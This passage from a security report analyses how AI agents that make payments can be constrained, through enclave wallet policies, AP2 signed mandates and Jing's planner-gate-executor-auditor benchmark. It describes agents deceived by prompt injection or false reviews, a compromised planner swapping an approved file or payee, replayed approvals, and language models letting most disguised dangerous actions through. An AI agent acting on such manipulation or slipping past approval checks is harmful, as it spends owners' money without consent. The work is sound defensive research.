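| Sign a transfer of 0.5 ETH to supplier A | Accepted | Accepted |
| Sign a transfer of 0.5 ETH to a stranger | Refused | Refused |
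| Sign and send 50 ETH to a stranger | Refused | Accepted |
| Sign a bare digest | Refused | Accepted |

An Ethereum signature covers a transaction's digest, a short number computed from the longer message. If the agent asks the enclave to sign a bare digest, the policy cannot distinguish a harmless message from a transfer of the whole balance. The owner should therefore write a rule for every type of operation and reject those the agent does not need.

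Rules at different levels can also conflict. For wallets that use API keys, a project-wide rule that matches a transaction overrides a rule for a single account. If the project's rule accepts payments of up to 1 ETH and the rule for an untested agent's account rejects anything above 0.1 ETH, the agent can still spend 0.5 ETH. An owner can find such mistakes by testing a policy before funding the account, and should repeat the tests when the provider changes its documentation.

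Coinbase also lets an owner pause a policy without deleting its rules. Anyone who can pause a policy can lift its limits, at least temporarily, so the owner should guard that permission as closely as the permission to edit the rules.

### Payments that pass the rules

An enclave signs any properly authenticated request that its policy allows, even if the agent that sent it was deceived. The amount an account can lose to a false invoice therefore depends on that policy.

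A list of permitted payees works well for a wholesaler with twenty suppliers, but less well for an agent that buys data from unfamiliar sellers. Coinbase markets its agent wallets partly for such purchases, and the wallets support x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online services without a person's involvement. An owner who wants the agent to find new sellers has to let it pay unlisted payees and rely mainly on spending limits.

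Coinbase also blocks transfers that it identifies as high-risk or that involve sanctioned addresses. These rules are a list of prohibitions, so they have the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder described. A thief can create a new address in moments, and it may have no history to screen.

Spending limits cap the loss only if the agent cannot reset them. For example, an agent allowed $50 per session could spend $500 by logging in ten times if it can read its own login codes and each login starts a new session. A daily limit for the account avoids this. The simplest limit is to keep only a small balance in the agent's wallet, and this works even if the spending rules are wrong.

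### Attestation and the program in the enclave

The owner also depends on the program that applies the rules. Coinbase packages this program with an operating system and other supporting software in a single file. When the enclave starts, AWS's hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among its users, computes digests of the file's contents. These digests are the measurements, and changing even one character of the program changes them.

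The hypervisor signs the measurements, and its signature traces back to an AWS root key. A remote party checks that the signature is genuine and that the measurements match those of a program it accepts. In Coinbase's design, the remote party is AWS's key service. The service's access policy can list the permitted measurements, so it would not help a modified signing program decrypt the keys.

A valid attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. The hardware will also sign the measurements of a program with a hidden fault. To connect the measurements to the program's behaviour, someone has to read the source code, build the file from it and confirm that the digests match. AWS says Coinbase's file format helps make such builds reproducible. A customer without the source code can confirm only that the program has not changed.

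Coinbase must be able to change the program, at least to fix faults. Each new version has new measurements, which someone has to add to the key service's access policy. Anyone who could both change that policy and install a program could authorise one that reveals every key. The engineers describe a dedicated AWS account, a single permitted connection and several layers of access control, but they don't say who may approve new measurements or how many people must agree. Coinbase's claim that it never sees unencrypted keys therefore depends on its own procedures as well as on the enclave.

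Turnkey, another provider, uses Nitro Enclaves but relies less on services outside the enclave. According to AWS, Turnkey runs its policy engine inside an enclave, along with key generation and signing. Coinbase's signer confirms that the rules have been evaluated, but its engineers do not make clear whether the evaluation itself happens inside an enclave. If it happens on an ordinary server, an intruder there might be able to report that a forbidden payment had passed.

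Turnkey also does not use AWS's key service. It encrypts stored keys with a key derived from a master secret that exists only inside the enclaves, so nobody can release the stored keys by editing an AWS access policy. But a new version of Turnkey's program needs the master secret too, and whoever controls how it gets the secret has similar power over the stored keys.

The table lists who could move money from an account at Coinbase.

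| Party | What it could do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with working credentials | Make any payment that the rules allow | The rules and the balance |
| Holder of those credentials who can also modify policies | Take the whole balance | The owner's control of permissions |
| Intruder on Coinbase's ordinary servers | Block payments | The Wallet Secret's signature, which the intruder cannot forge |
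| Coinbase staff who can approve and install a new program | Take the money in every account | Coinbase's internal procedures |
| AWS | Read keys or vouch for a false program | AWS's own controls |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, supports the last row. Its author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves. The post argues that Nitro is not a hardware enclave in Intel and AMD's sense, because it has no memory encryption. Nitro relies on AWS's control of the machine for protection and offers none against an AWS insider with physical access. But the post praises Nitro's attestation as the simplest to check, since one signature covers both the program and the company that operates the machine.

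### The physical attacks of 2025

Intel and AMD protect an enclave by encrypting its memory. Three attacks disclosed in September and October 2025 defeated this protection, each using a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. Together they affected Intel's SGX, which protects part of a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

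| Attack | Technology | Equipment | Access | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Physical | Protected data, and the ability to corrupt or replay it |
| WireTap | SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical, for less than 45 minutes | A key that signs Intel attestations |
| TEE.fail | TDX and SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical, plus control of the operating system's core | Encryption keys, in some cases including attestation keys |

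Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM device. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device behaved normally during server startup and passed every trust check, and the researchers could then switch it to attack. Among Intel's processors, Battering RAM and WireTap worked against third-generation Xeon server chips. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extended WireTap into TEE.fail, which worked against the fourth and fifth generations and the Xeon 6.

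TEE.fail also worked on fully updated machines. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that stolen attestation keys can undermine Nvidia's protection for AI workloads on its graphics processors. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes, while the Ritual employee says about 15. Either would be short enough for a dishonest technician to carry out the attack during a visit.

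A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen wallet key. An attacker with the attestation key can run any program on an unprotected computer and present it as a genuine enclave, and other parties may then send it their secrets. WireTap used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on enclaves for privacy, and received the seed from which the network's machines derive their shared secrets. TEE.fail forged an attestation that passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust even though its measurements were meaningless.

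Intel responded that its technology is not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and it maintained that position in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD took the same position and planned no firmware update, according to the post on the research forum.

This answer is reasonable for a company that runs enclaves on its own guarded premises and mainly fears intruders over the network. It is less satisfactory for a customer who chose an enclave to avoid having to trust the cloud provider, because the provider has physical access to every machine. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's enclave technology, considers avoiding that trust a poor reason to use enclaves. In remarks the forum post quotes, she argues that enclaves are useful because they make it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data.

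None of the three attacks was demonstrated on Nitro, so they do not show that a visitor with a $1,000 device could take keys from Coinbase. A stolen Intel key also cannot sign an AWS attestation. But Coinbase's customers rely on AWS to keep dishonest people away from its machines, much as customers of an Intel or AMD enclave now have to rely on their provider.

The hardware weakness remained in 2026. *TEE Anchor*, a paper published that September, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to memory encryption that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same location. Fixing this would require changing the processor. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The paper therefore describes waiting for new hardware as unrealistic.

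The main change has been in how operators vouch for their machines. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A remote party can require both a valid attestation and an endorsement from an operator it trusts, so an attacker with a stolen key must also impersonate an endorsed machine. If the operator resets a compromised machine, its identity changes and the old endorsement no longer applies. When the forum post appeared, Intel had published the scheme but not the tools for it. *TEE Anchor* also proposes endorsement by organisations. Both make it harder to pass off a machine in someone's basement as one in a guarded building, but neither protects the customer from a dishonest operator.

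### Spreading key shares over several clouds

A wallet provider could reduce its dependence on one operator by combining enclaves with threshold signing. It might put one key share in a Nitro enclave at AWS, another in an Intel enclave at Google and a third in an AMD enclave at Microsoft, and require any two shares to sign.

Splitting a key protects it during signing only if the shares stay apart. Privy, which provides wallets for applications, splits each key into two shares protected in different ways, but reassembles the key inside an enclave to sign. The split makes a stolen database less useful, but it does not help if an attacker can read the enclave's memory while the key is whole.

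Adding operators can make a secret less safe if each one receives a complete copy. Suppose each of three clouds has a 1% chance of leaking what it holds in a given year, and the leaks are independent. With a full copy of the key in each cloud, the chance of losing it is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%. With a two-out-of-three split, at least two clouds have to leak:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The risk is about 0.03%, roughly 100 times lower than with three copies and 33 times lower than with a single enclave. These percentages are only illustrative. A common-cause failure with a 0.5% chance of exposing all three clouds would raise the risk to about 0.53%.

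One such weakness could be in the processors. TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD processors, so using different makers does not guarantee different flaws. An attacker would still need physical access to machines in two companies' buildings, which is a considerable obstacle. A fault in the signing software would be easier to exploit because it could expose every share without physical access to any machine, as the THORChain theft showed. An administrator with access to all three cloud accounts would undo the division entirely. All three companies are also American, and according to the forum post, a country could legally compel every operator within it.

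Attestation gives stronger evidence on some clouds than on others that the shares are in different places. The comparison below follows the post's assessment of the three clouds' products as of early 2026.

| Cloud | What a remote party can confirm | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | The program's measurements, and that AWS operates the machine | AWS's hardware, software and staff |
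| Google Cloud with Intel TDX | A genuine Intel processor, and startup software that matches Google's published file | That the machine is Google's, and that the startup software is safe |
| Microsoft Azure | That Microsoft operates the machine | A layer of Microsoft software that outsiders cannot match to its published source code |

The gap at Google matters most when a share needs replacing. If the other two enclaves will issue a new share to any machine with a valid Intel attestation, an attacker with a stolen attestation key might be able to get one using a home computer. The provider can prevent this by also requiring proof of who operates the machine. Google was reportedly working on such proof, and it already signs attestations for its separate service for packaged programs.

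Signing also takes longer. There is no published measurement of this exact arrangement, but adding four rounds of messages at 0.1 seconds each to Guardian's median of 1.1 seconds on one computer gives a rough estimate of 1.5 seconds, compared with Coinbase's 0.2. The wholesaler would hardly notice the delay when paying an invoice, but an agent that made 1,000 payments for data one after another would wait about 22 minutes longer. Placing the enclaves in neighbouring data centres would shorten the message delays, but a fire or power failure might then affect more than one enclave.

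Coinbase's Nitro enclave can reach only AWS's key service, but a threshold signer would also need to exchange messages with the other clouds. All its traffic would pass through the ordinary machine that hosts the enclave. Ritual found that this connection severely slowed demanding workloads, while Coinbase's engineers raised the throughput of their key-service requests more than tenfold by improving the software. A wallet provider would have to test whether the connection could handle its own volume of signatures.

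For an agent's spending money, the extra clouds are probably not worth the delay and the work of running them, because a small balance already limits the loss. They make more sense for a provider such as Coinbase, where one faulty program or dishonest insider could affect every customer's account. Even then, each enclave should check the payment rules itself, as in Silence Laboratories' design.

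## Payment roles split between agents in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) divides a purchase among parties that may belong to different companies, unlike the wallets described so far, in which one owner or provider sets up all the parties to a payment. An agent chooses the goods, another party holds the card number, and the merchant and its payment processor collect the money. The agent never has the card number, and the party that does should release a payment only after checking a signed record of what the user approved.

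Google published AP2 on 16 September 2025 as an open set of rules for the messages between these parties. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, reported that Google transferred it the following April to the alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys. Google's stated aim, in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, was to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. Google released version 0.2 at the same time, and the FIDO Alliance describes payments made in the user's absence as a key addition. The documentation was still at version 0.2 in late August.

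Few companies seem to use AP2 yet. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, found no widely adopted implementation in early 2026. Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, rated AP2 at "early pilots" on 28 July and knew of no verified production deployment by an outside company. But AP2 leaves nothing on a website for Lumar's software to detect, so Lumar could have missed an unannounced deployment.

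### What each party can see, sign and refuse

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. Four are the shopping agent, the credential provider (which holds the card or other means of payment), the merchant and the merchant's payment processor. The fifth is the trusted surface, a screen, such as a wallet app, that shows the user a purchase and collects their approval. The trusted surface must run on fixed program code. Language models may handle communication for the other roles, but fixed code must still check the signed records.

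AP2 calls these records mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider and the processor.

| Party | Sees | Signs | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, through the trusted surface | The proposed order and payment | The mandates | Any purchase that needs approval |
| Shopping agent | The order, both mandates and a description of the card | The final mandates, if the user is absent | Any purchase, by not submitting it |
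| Credential provider | The payment mandate and a digest of the order | A receipt explaining any refusal | A payment outside the mandate |
| Merchant | The order and the checkout mandate | The order and a checkout receipt | An order that does not match the mandate |
| Payment processor | The payment mandate and a digest of the order | A payment receipt | A payment meant for another order |

The credential provider approves a payment by issuing a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that purchase. The agent sends the token to the merchant.

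How much splitting the roles divides control depends on who fills them. AP2 lets one company fill all five, and the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a shopping agent's provider that also acts as credential provider.

### What the mandates contain

A closed mandate authorises one particular order. The table combines the fields from AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate*.

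| Mandate | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Both | `vct` | The type of mandate and its version |
| Both | `iat`, `exp` | Optional times of creation and expiry |
| Checkout | `checkout_jwt` | The order, with the merchant's signature |
| Checkout | `checkout_hash` | A digest of the signed order |
| Payment | `transaction_id` | The same digest |
| Payment | `payee` | The merchant that receives the money |
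| Payment | `payment_amount` | The currency, and the amount in cents |
| Payment | `payment_instrument` | The card or other means of payment |
| Payment | `pisp` | Optionally, the company that starts a bank transfer |
| Payment | `execution_date` | Optionally, a later date for the payment |
| Payment | `risk_data` | Optional signs of fraud risk that the trusted surface collected |

The shared digest ties the payment to the order, so a thief cannot use a stolen payment mandate for different goods. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026), which applies AP2 to online shopping, requires merchants to sign their prices and items. The checkout mandate must include that signature, so neither side can later change the terms without detection.

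An open mandate sets the user's limits for an order that does not exist yet. These can cover the merchants, items, cards, amount, dates, total budget and number of uses. The mandate also contains the agent's public key, so that only an agent with the matching private key can use it. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a party that does not recognise a limit to treat it as unmet, which prevents outdated software from ignoring it.

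The documentation is unclear about units, which could lead to the wrong limit being applied. It defines the amount limit as a whole number of cents, but one example uses 100.50. It gives no unit for the budget limit, and the example there is 1000.00. For a $5,000 limit, the agent's software should enter 500000 as the maximum amount. If it also enters 500000 as the budget and the credential provider reads that as dollars, the budget becomes $500,000.

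### An equipment order with the user present

Suppose the wholesaler wants a packing machine for no more than $5,000, and a supplier offers one for $4,800. With the owner present, the purchase goes through these steps:

1. The agent assembles the order with the supplier, which signs it.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which cards are available and selects one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to the owner. After the owner approves with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs them.
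4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier. The supplier compares the mandate with its current version of the order and asks its processor to collect the payment.
6. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this order, then sends a signed receipt to the agent and the credential provider. The supplier sends the agent a receipt for the order.

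The owner's bank can still ask for its usual extra confirmation. According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the mandates, because the owner approves the finished order anyway. The mandates matter more when the owner is not there to approve it.

### The same purchase under a standing instruction

Suppose the machine costs $5,600 and the owner wants the agent to buy it when the price falls to $5,000 or less. The agent drafts two open mandates that specify the machine, two acceptable suppliers, one card and the $5,000 limit. The owner approves them on the trusted surface and leaves.

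Three weeks later, one supplier lowers its price to $4,900. The agent obtains a signed order and signs the closed mandates with its own key. It sends these with the owner's open mandates so the credential provider can check the payee, card and amount, and the supplier can check the items. A supplier that isn't sure the order meets the owner's conditions can return an error that brings the owner back to approve it.

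AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample open mandates last one hour. This mandate would have to last weeks, so anyone who took over the agent would have much longer to use the mandate.

### Which party would stop a bad payment

| Bad payment | Owner present | Standing instruction |
|---|---|---|
| To a stranger | The owner, or the credential provider if someone changes the payee after signing | The credential provider, if the mandate lists permitted payees |
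| $6,200, over the limit | The owner, or the credential provider if someone changes the amount after signing | The credential provider |
| $4,990 for a machine worth $3,000 | The owner, if the owner knows the price | Nobody |
| A second charge of $4,900 | The owner, if it needs a new mandate | The agent must avoid it, and the credential provider or processor may refuse it |

The supplier also has to check that it is on the list of permitted merchants, but this does little against a dishonest supplier, which would be checking itself. The credential provider can stop a payment to the wrong company, but it cannot tell whether the order is for the right machine, because AP2 protects the user's privacy by giving it only a digest of the order. Checking the items is therefore left to the supplier.

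The digest also does not show that the order's total equals the amount in the payment mandate. The published rules do not expressly require any party to compare the two. The processor is well placed to make this comparison, since it has the payment mandate and knows how much the supplier wants to charge.

Protection against repeated charges is the weakest part of the arrangement. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires the shopping agent not to sign a second order under the same open mandate until it receives a signed rejection of the first. The page assigns this duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model, although it assumes elsewhere that an outsider can take over the model. The assignment is probably a mistake, because the implementation advice suggests that fixed code should check each mandate before the agent's key signs it.

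The owner can strengthen the protection by limiting the open mandate to one use and a total budget of $5,000. The credential provider then has to keep count of payments and refuse a second $4,900 order, which would bring the total to $9,800. But if the mandate permits cards from two providers, each may count only the payments it sees, so the owner should also list a single card.

### Valid mandates for the wrong purchase

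The agent drafts the mandate that later limits it, so the mandate can contain a misunderstanding before anyone signs it. In an example from AP2, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard limits can express the price and the number of tickets, but they leave the location to the agent's judgement unless the agent already knows the item numbers of suitable seats.

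An owner can also be misled into approving the wrong item. An open mandate lists each acceptable item by number and title, and the owner reads the title, but the supplier matches only the number. A deceived agent could pair the title "packing machine" with the number of a more expensive model from the same supplier, and the owner's signature would be valid for the wrong goods. The trusted surface could prevent this by looking up the title for each number instead of relying on the agent's. AP2's sample request to a wallet also separates the text for display from the data for signing, so the wallet must check that they match.

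Mao and colleagues place such failures in a wider pattern, in which a compromise in one part of a system causes harm in another without triggering that part's defences. They derived 12 such attack paths from 37 works, selected from 1,373 database search results, and another 105 from other sources. Two people independently labelled a sample, and their agreement on the full path scored 0.87 for the 17 entries both completed, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the categories are usable, but the survey did not measure how often any attack succeeds against AP2. It also describes AP2 as a way for agents to negotiate "payment intents", which fits version 0.2 poorly.

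There is no known reply from the AP2 project, but its current specification accepts the main point. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on the mandate's limits to cap the loss from a manipulated purchase. For the wholesaler, that cap is $5,000 if the credential provider also prevents repeated charges.

### When the parties disagree about an order

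Suppose the supplier adds a $150 delivery charge after the owner has approved the $4,800 order. The new order has a different digest, and AP2 requires the supplier to reject a mandate for the old one. The owner doesn't pay the unapproved charge, but the credential provider may already have issued a token. The supplier sends its rejection only to the agent, so the provider may not learn that the order failed unless the agent reports it.

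If the connection fails after the supplier charges the card but before the receipts arrive, the agent cannot tell whether it has paid. AP2 forbids the agent to use the open mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection. This avoids a double payment but may block the purchase until the mandate expires.

An agent that ignores the rule and requests a new order may pay twice. AP2 requires the supplier's signature to include randomness so that nobody can guess an order's contents and confirm the guess by comparing digests. A second order for the same machine at the same price therefore gets a different digest, and a processor that checks for repeated digests treats the two orders as separate purchases. If a company places 1,000 orders a year at $4,800 each and loses the receipts for 1% of them after payment, an agent that requests a new order each time will spend an extra $48,000 a year.

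Since the order and the payment have separate receipts, the agent should compare the two before it acts:

| Payment receipt | Checkout receipt | Likely situation | Safe next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | The supplier has the money and the order | Stop using the mandate |
| Success | Error | The supplier has the money but rejected the order | Request a refund before reordering |
| Success | Missing | The payment succeeded, but the order is uncertain | Ask the supplier about the original order |
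| Error | Error | The purchase failed | Try again within the limits |
| Missing | Missing | Unknown | Ask the supplier and the credential provider, and do not pay again |

AP2 leaves the messages for such enquiries to the surrounding shopping system, so a buyer should confirm that the system offers them before letting an agent retry orders.

### Who bears the loss

If a false product review persuades the wholesaler's agent to buy an unsuitable machine for $4,900, the purchase can go through even though everyone else follows their rules. The owner approves the limit, the credential provider checks it, the supplier delivers what it promised, and the processor charges the correct amount.

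The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an article on the first version, lists unclear liability among the problems AP2 should solve and presents AP2's mandates as signed contracts. PayPal, which takes part in AP2, says the mandates give merchants evidence they can use in disputes. The evidence is useful if the owner denies approving a purchase, or if the supplier claims to have agreed to a different price. It does not include the review that misled the agent or settle whether the owner or the agent's developer should pay. AP2's documentation says only that the protocol supplies evidence to help payment networks set rules on liability.

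The value of the evidence also depends on who signed for the owner. An outside issuer, such as a bank, may vouch for the trusted surface. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent may run the trusted surface and sign with its own key. That signature is weaker evidence that the owner consented, because the company may later be a party to the dispute. AP2 requires the company to keep the signing key away from the agent.

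The parties must also be able to find the records. AP2 describes how to check that the mandates and receipts belong together, but it sets no retention period and provides no automatic way to retrieve them. An individual proposal on the website of the IETF, an internet standards body, would link the mandates to evidence that the money moved, but it still uses the mandate names from before AP2 version 0.2.

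### When the account is a company treasury

AP2's mandates record a user's approval, but a company must also know whether that person may spend its money. Tacl and colleagues point out that control of a key proves neither identity nor authority within an organisation. The standard mandates have no field for the signer's job or a second approver. A company could define an extra limit requiring the finance director's approval, but any credential provider that it uses would refuse its payments if the provider didn't support that limit.

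Budgets also need to cover more than one mandate. An AP2 budget applies to a single open mandate, so ten employees who each approve a $5,000 mandate can commit the company to $50,000. Dakota, whose software handles business payments, deals with a similar problem. Its rules can give each payee a separate budget, so adding a payee would raise the total an agent can spend. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments before a customer adds a payee.

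Several agents can also exceed a shared budget by acting at the same time. If the company has $8,000 left for the month, two orders of $4,900 each pass when checked separately, even though they total $9,800. Tacl and colleagues propose reserving the money before authorising a payment. The first order would reserve $4,900 and leave $3,100, so the second would fail. Parts of their design are still proposals.

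Mistaken payments may also be harder to recover when they are made from a blockchain account. A cardholder can dispute a second $4,900 charge, but a company that pays from a blockchain account depends on the supplier to return the money. AP2 supports blockchain payments and includes a sample that uses x402. When a payment method sends money directly to the supplier, the supplier receives confirmation only afterwards, so the credential provider's check is the last one before the money leaves.

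A company that runs its own treasury wallet may be its own credential provider. If one administrator controls the wallet, the trusted surface and the agent, that person can authorize payments alone, even though AP2 treats the three as separate roles. The company can separate control again by giving the wallet's rules and signing key to people who cannot change the agent or the trusted surface.

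## A measured test of planner, gate, executor and auditor

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how many harmful actions get through when a developer divides an agent's power to act among four roles. Jing's system governs what an agent does to a Windows computer, such as running commands and changing files, and does not handle accounts or money. Guardian's published tests offer no comparable figures because they timed the wallet but did not attack it.

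The findings about approvals and records apply to payments, because a payment also passes from a drafter to a checker and then a sender. The attack rates apply less well, because many of the attacks exploit the different ways to write the same computer command, whereas a payment has a few fixed fields, such as payee, amount and currency.

### Four roles on one machine

A planner drafts actions. A policy gate, which is fixed program code with 17 rules, checks each action and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". An executor with the privileges needed to act runs an action only after rechecking its approval. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

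"Ask" means a person has to approve the action on the spot, and silence counts as a refusal. In the main results, however, Jing counts every "ask" as if the action had gone ahead, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request.

Jing also assumes that an attacker controls the agent completely. The attacker can propose anything, alter a file after the gate has approved it, and resubmit an old approval, but cannot change the gate, its rules or the log. An operating-system sandbox is meant to protect these by restricting which files the agent can change. All four roles run on one machine, so an intruder with administrator access would control every role, and the effective threshold would be one.

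### What each layer stopped

Jing wrote 313 test cases and ran them on eight variants of the system, from no protection to the full configuration.

| Type of case | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 54 | Whether the system refuses harmless tasks |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 | Whether it stops plain requests to do damage |
| Bypass attacks | 122 | Whether it stops dangerous requests in disguise |
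| Tampering with approvals | 31 | Whether an approval covers only the approved action |
| Deliberate faults | 32 | Whether it refuses to act when a part is broken |

Five of the bypass attacks could not run on the computer at all, so Jing's main attack rates use the other 117.

| Configuration | Bypass attacks let through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 (98.3%) | None |
| Simple gate | 51 (43.6%) | None |
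| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) | None |
| All four roles and the sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The simple gate stopped 64 attacks. Moving to all four roles stopped only 15 more, and that step also changed how requests reach the gate and how the system handles faults, so the division of duties may not account for all 15. The sandbox, which is part of the operating system, then stopped 27 of the remaining 36. Jing warns against attributing its effect to the four roles.

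The roles still depend on the sandbox, because an agent that could edit the gate's rules would not need to evade them. When Jing tested attacks without the sandbox, two of them reached the live system and deleted a protected file. For an account, the nearest equivalent to the sandbox is key storage that the agent cannot bypass, such as an enclave or a second key share. The wholesaler whose two agents could both read the key had a gate but no such storage.

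The 7.7% is an estimate from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, and five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect (7.6%). The model had also predicted that five of the 94 would take effect, but it picked five different attacks, so the close match is partly luck. A paired test gives better evidence that the sandbox matters. When Jing ran 88 attacks with and without it, 45 succeeded only without it, and none succeeded only with it.

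The headline rate of 7.7% also leaves out the openly dangerous operations. The full configuration has a false-allow rate of 23.0%, or 17 of the 74. Some of these may be requests that the gate referred to a person, who could have refused them. But an owner who reads only the headline rate would underestimate the harm an unattended agent could still do.

All six refusals of harmless tasks came from the sandbox. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox did not let the agent change, so some tasks failed after the gate had approved them. A company would have the same trouble if its gate allowed payments of up to $5,000 and its wallet stopped at $4,000. (Jing's model of the sandbox originally refused 11 harmless tasks, but five of them only read files, which the real sandbox permits.)

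Jing, an independent researcher, wrote the system, the rules and the attacks, and the paper has not yet been through peer review. Jing fixed the test cases before evaluating any version and did not change them afterwards, which is good practice. But the main results come from the fourth version of the system and the seventh revision of its rules. Failures on the benchmark had prompted repairs, so an attacker with new methods might succeed more often than 9 times in 117. Even for these same cases, the statistical uncertainty in the success rate runs from 4.1% to 14.0%.

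### Models with instructions to police themselves

For comparison, Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked each to judge 150 cases five times. Of the 2,250 calls, 2,164 produced a readable decision. By majority answer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 bypass cases (89.8%), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 56 (94.9%), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra all 59.

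The models were also inconsistent. Although Jing used the setting that minimises randomness, each model gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. A company that tested such an agent once could easily misjudge how it would handle the same request the next day.

These rates are less damning than they look, because Jing again counts "ask" as permission. GPT-6 Astra was told to ask for approval before a dangerous action, and it asked in 32.7% of all its calls. Many of these requests would count as successes in an office where someone answers them. The rates are fair for an agent working when nobody is available to answer, such as at night.

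The same convention understates how much the models disrupt harmless work. They blocked at most one of 30 harmless tasks, but Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of its calls on such tasks, and DeepSeek's model in 62.7%. An employee who has to confirm more than half of an agent's routine calls may soon stop reading the requests.

Jing used a smaller sample to test the models than to test the four-role system, so the rates of 89.8% and 7.7% are not a matched comparison. Still, the gap is so wide that sampling alone is unlikely to explain it. The experiment supports keeping the power to refuse an action outside the model that proposes it. Jing excludes cases where two agents collude or approve one another's requests.

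### A changed action under an old approval

Jing found four programming faults by running the benchmark and none by reviewing the design. One made the gate reject two kinds of valid request, and in the totals these rejections looked like extra caution. The other three affected what the roles pass to each other.

The most direct flaw let an agent get approval for one action and run another. The gate recorded a digest, or fingerprint, of the request's description but not of the file the executor would run. The agent could therefore submit a harmless file, wait for approval and then replace its contents. Jing tried seven versions of this attack on a decoy file, and two deleted the decoy.

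In the repaired system, the gate takes a fingerprint of the file itself, and the executor recomputes it just before running the file. None of the seven attacks then worked. The executor's check raised the number of approval-tampering cases stopped from 19 to 28 out of 31. It made no difference to the bypass attacks, where the gate approves the wrong action, and it caused no extra refusals of harmless tasks.

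A payment can serve as an illustration, although Jing's study contains none. The fingerprints below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

1. The planner drafts a payment of "40,000 to supplier X".
2. The gate checks the payment, computes its fingerprint, 7c1e, and approves 7c1e.
3. An intruder who controls the planner changes the payee to a stranger.
4. The executor computes the fingerprint of the payment it is about to send. It gets b920, finds no approval for b920 and refuses.

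Banks in the European Union already follow a similar rule for many online payments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the code that confirms a payment must be specific to its amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the code. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, notes that the regulation does not specify how to identify the payee; a bank could use the account number. In the illustration, the fingerprint should cover supplier X's account number as well as its name. A matching fingerprint still does not help if the approver saw a false payee on the screen.

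*L3M* (2026), a design for running agents that can extend their own abilities, has the same safeguard. No party both writes and runs a program, and each approval specifies the program's exact bytes. In its two-agent example, the builder cannot run what it builds, and the runner cannot change what it receives.

The executor's check takes time because it has to find the approval in the log. With 50,000 lines in the log, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing reduced this to less than 1 millisecond by searching backwards from the newest line. Finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds, down from 676, so an attacker could slow the system by repeatedly presenting very old approvals. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two.

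A fingerprint also cannot detect that circumstances have changed if the request stays the same. Suppose the gate confirms on Monday that supplier X is on the approved list, the company removes the supplier on Tuesday, and the executor sends the payment on Wednesday. The fingerprint still matches. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025), an early study of the flaw in agents built on language models, proposes merging the check and the action into one tool, so that nothing can change between the agent's calls. In this example, the executor would check the list again as it sends the money. There is little evidence on how often agents fail this way; *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, places only two papers in this category.

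### An approval used twice

An approval for the right action can still do harm if it works more than once. In one version of Jing's system, an agent could repeat an action by presenting an old approval, and the system stopped only 77.8% of such attempts. The repaired system stopped every attempt. It makes each approval valid for one use and has the executor record that use itself, because if a separate program kept the record and failed, a used approval would still appear unused.

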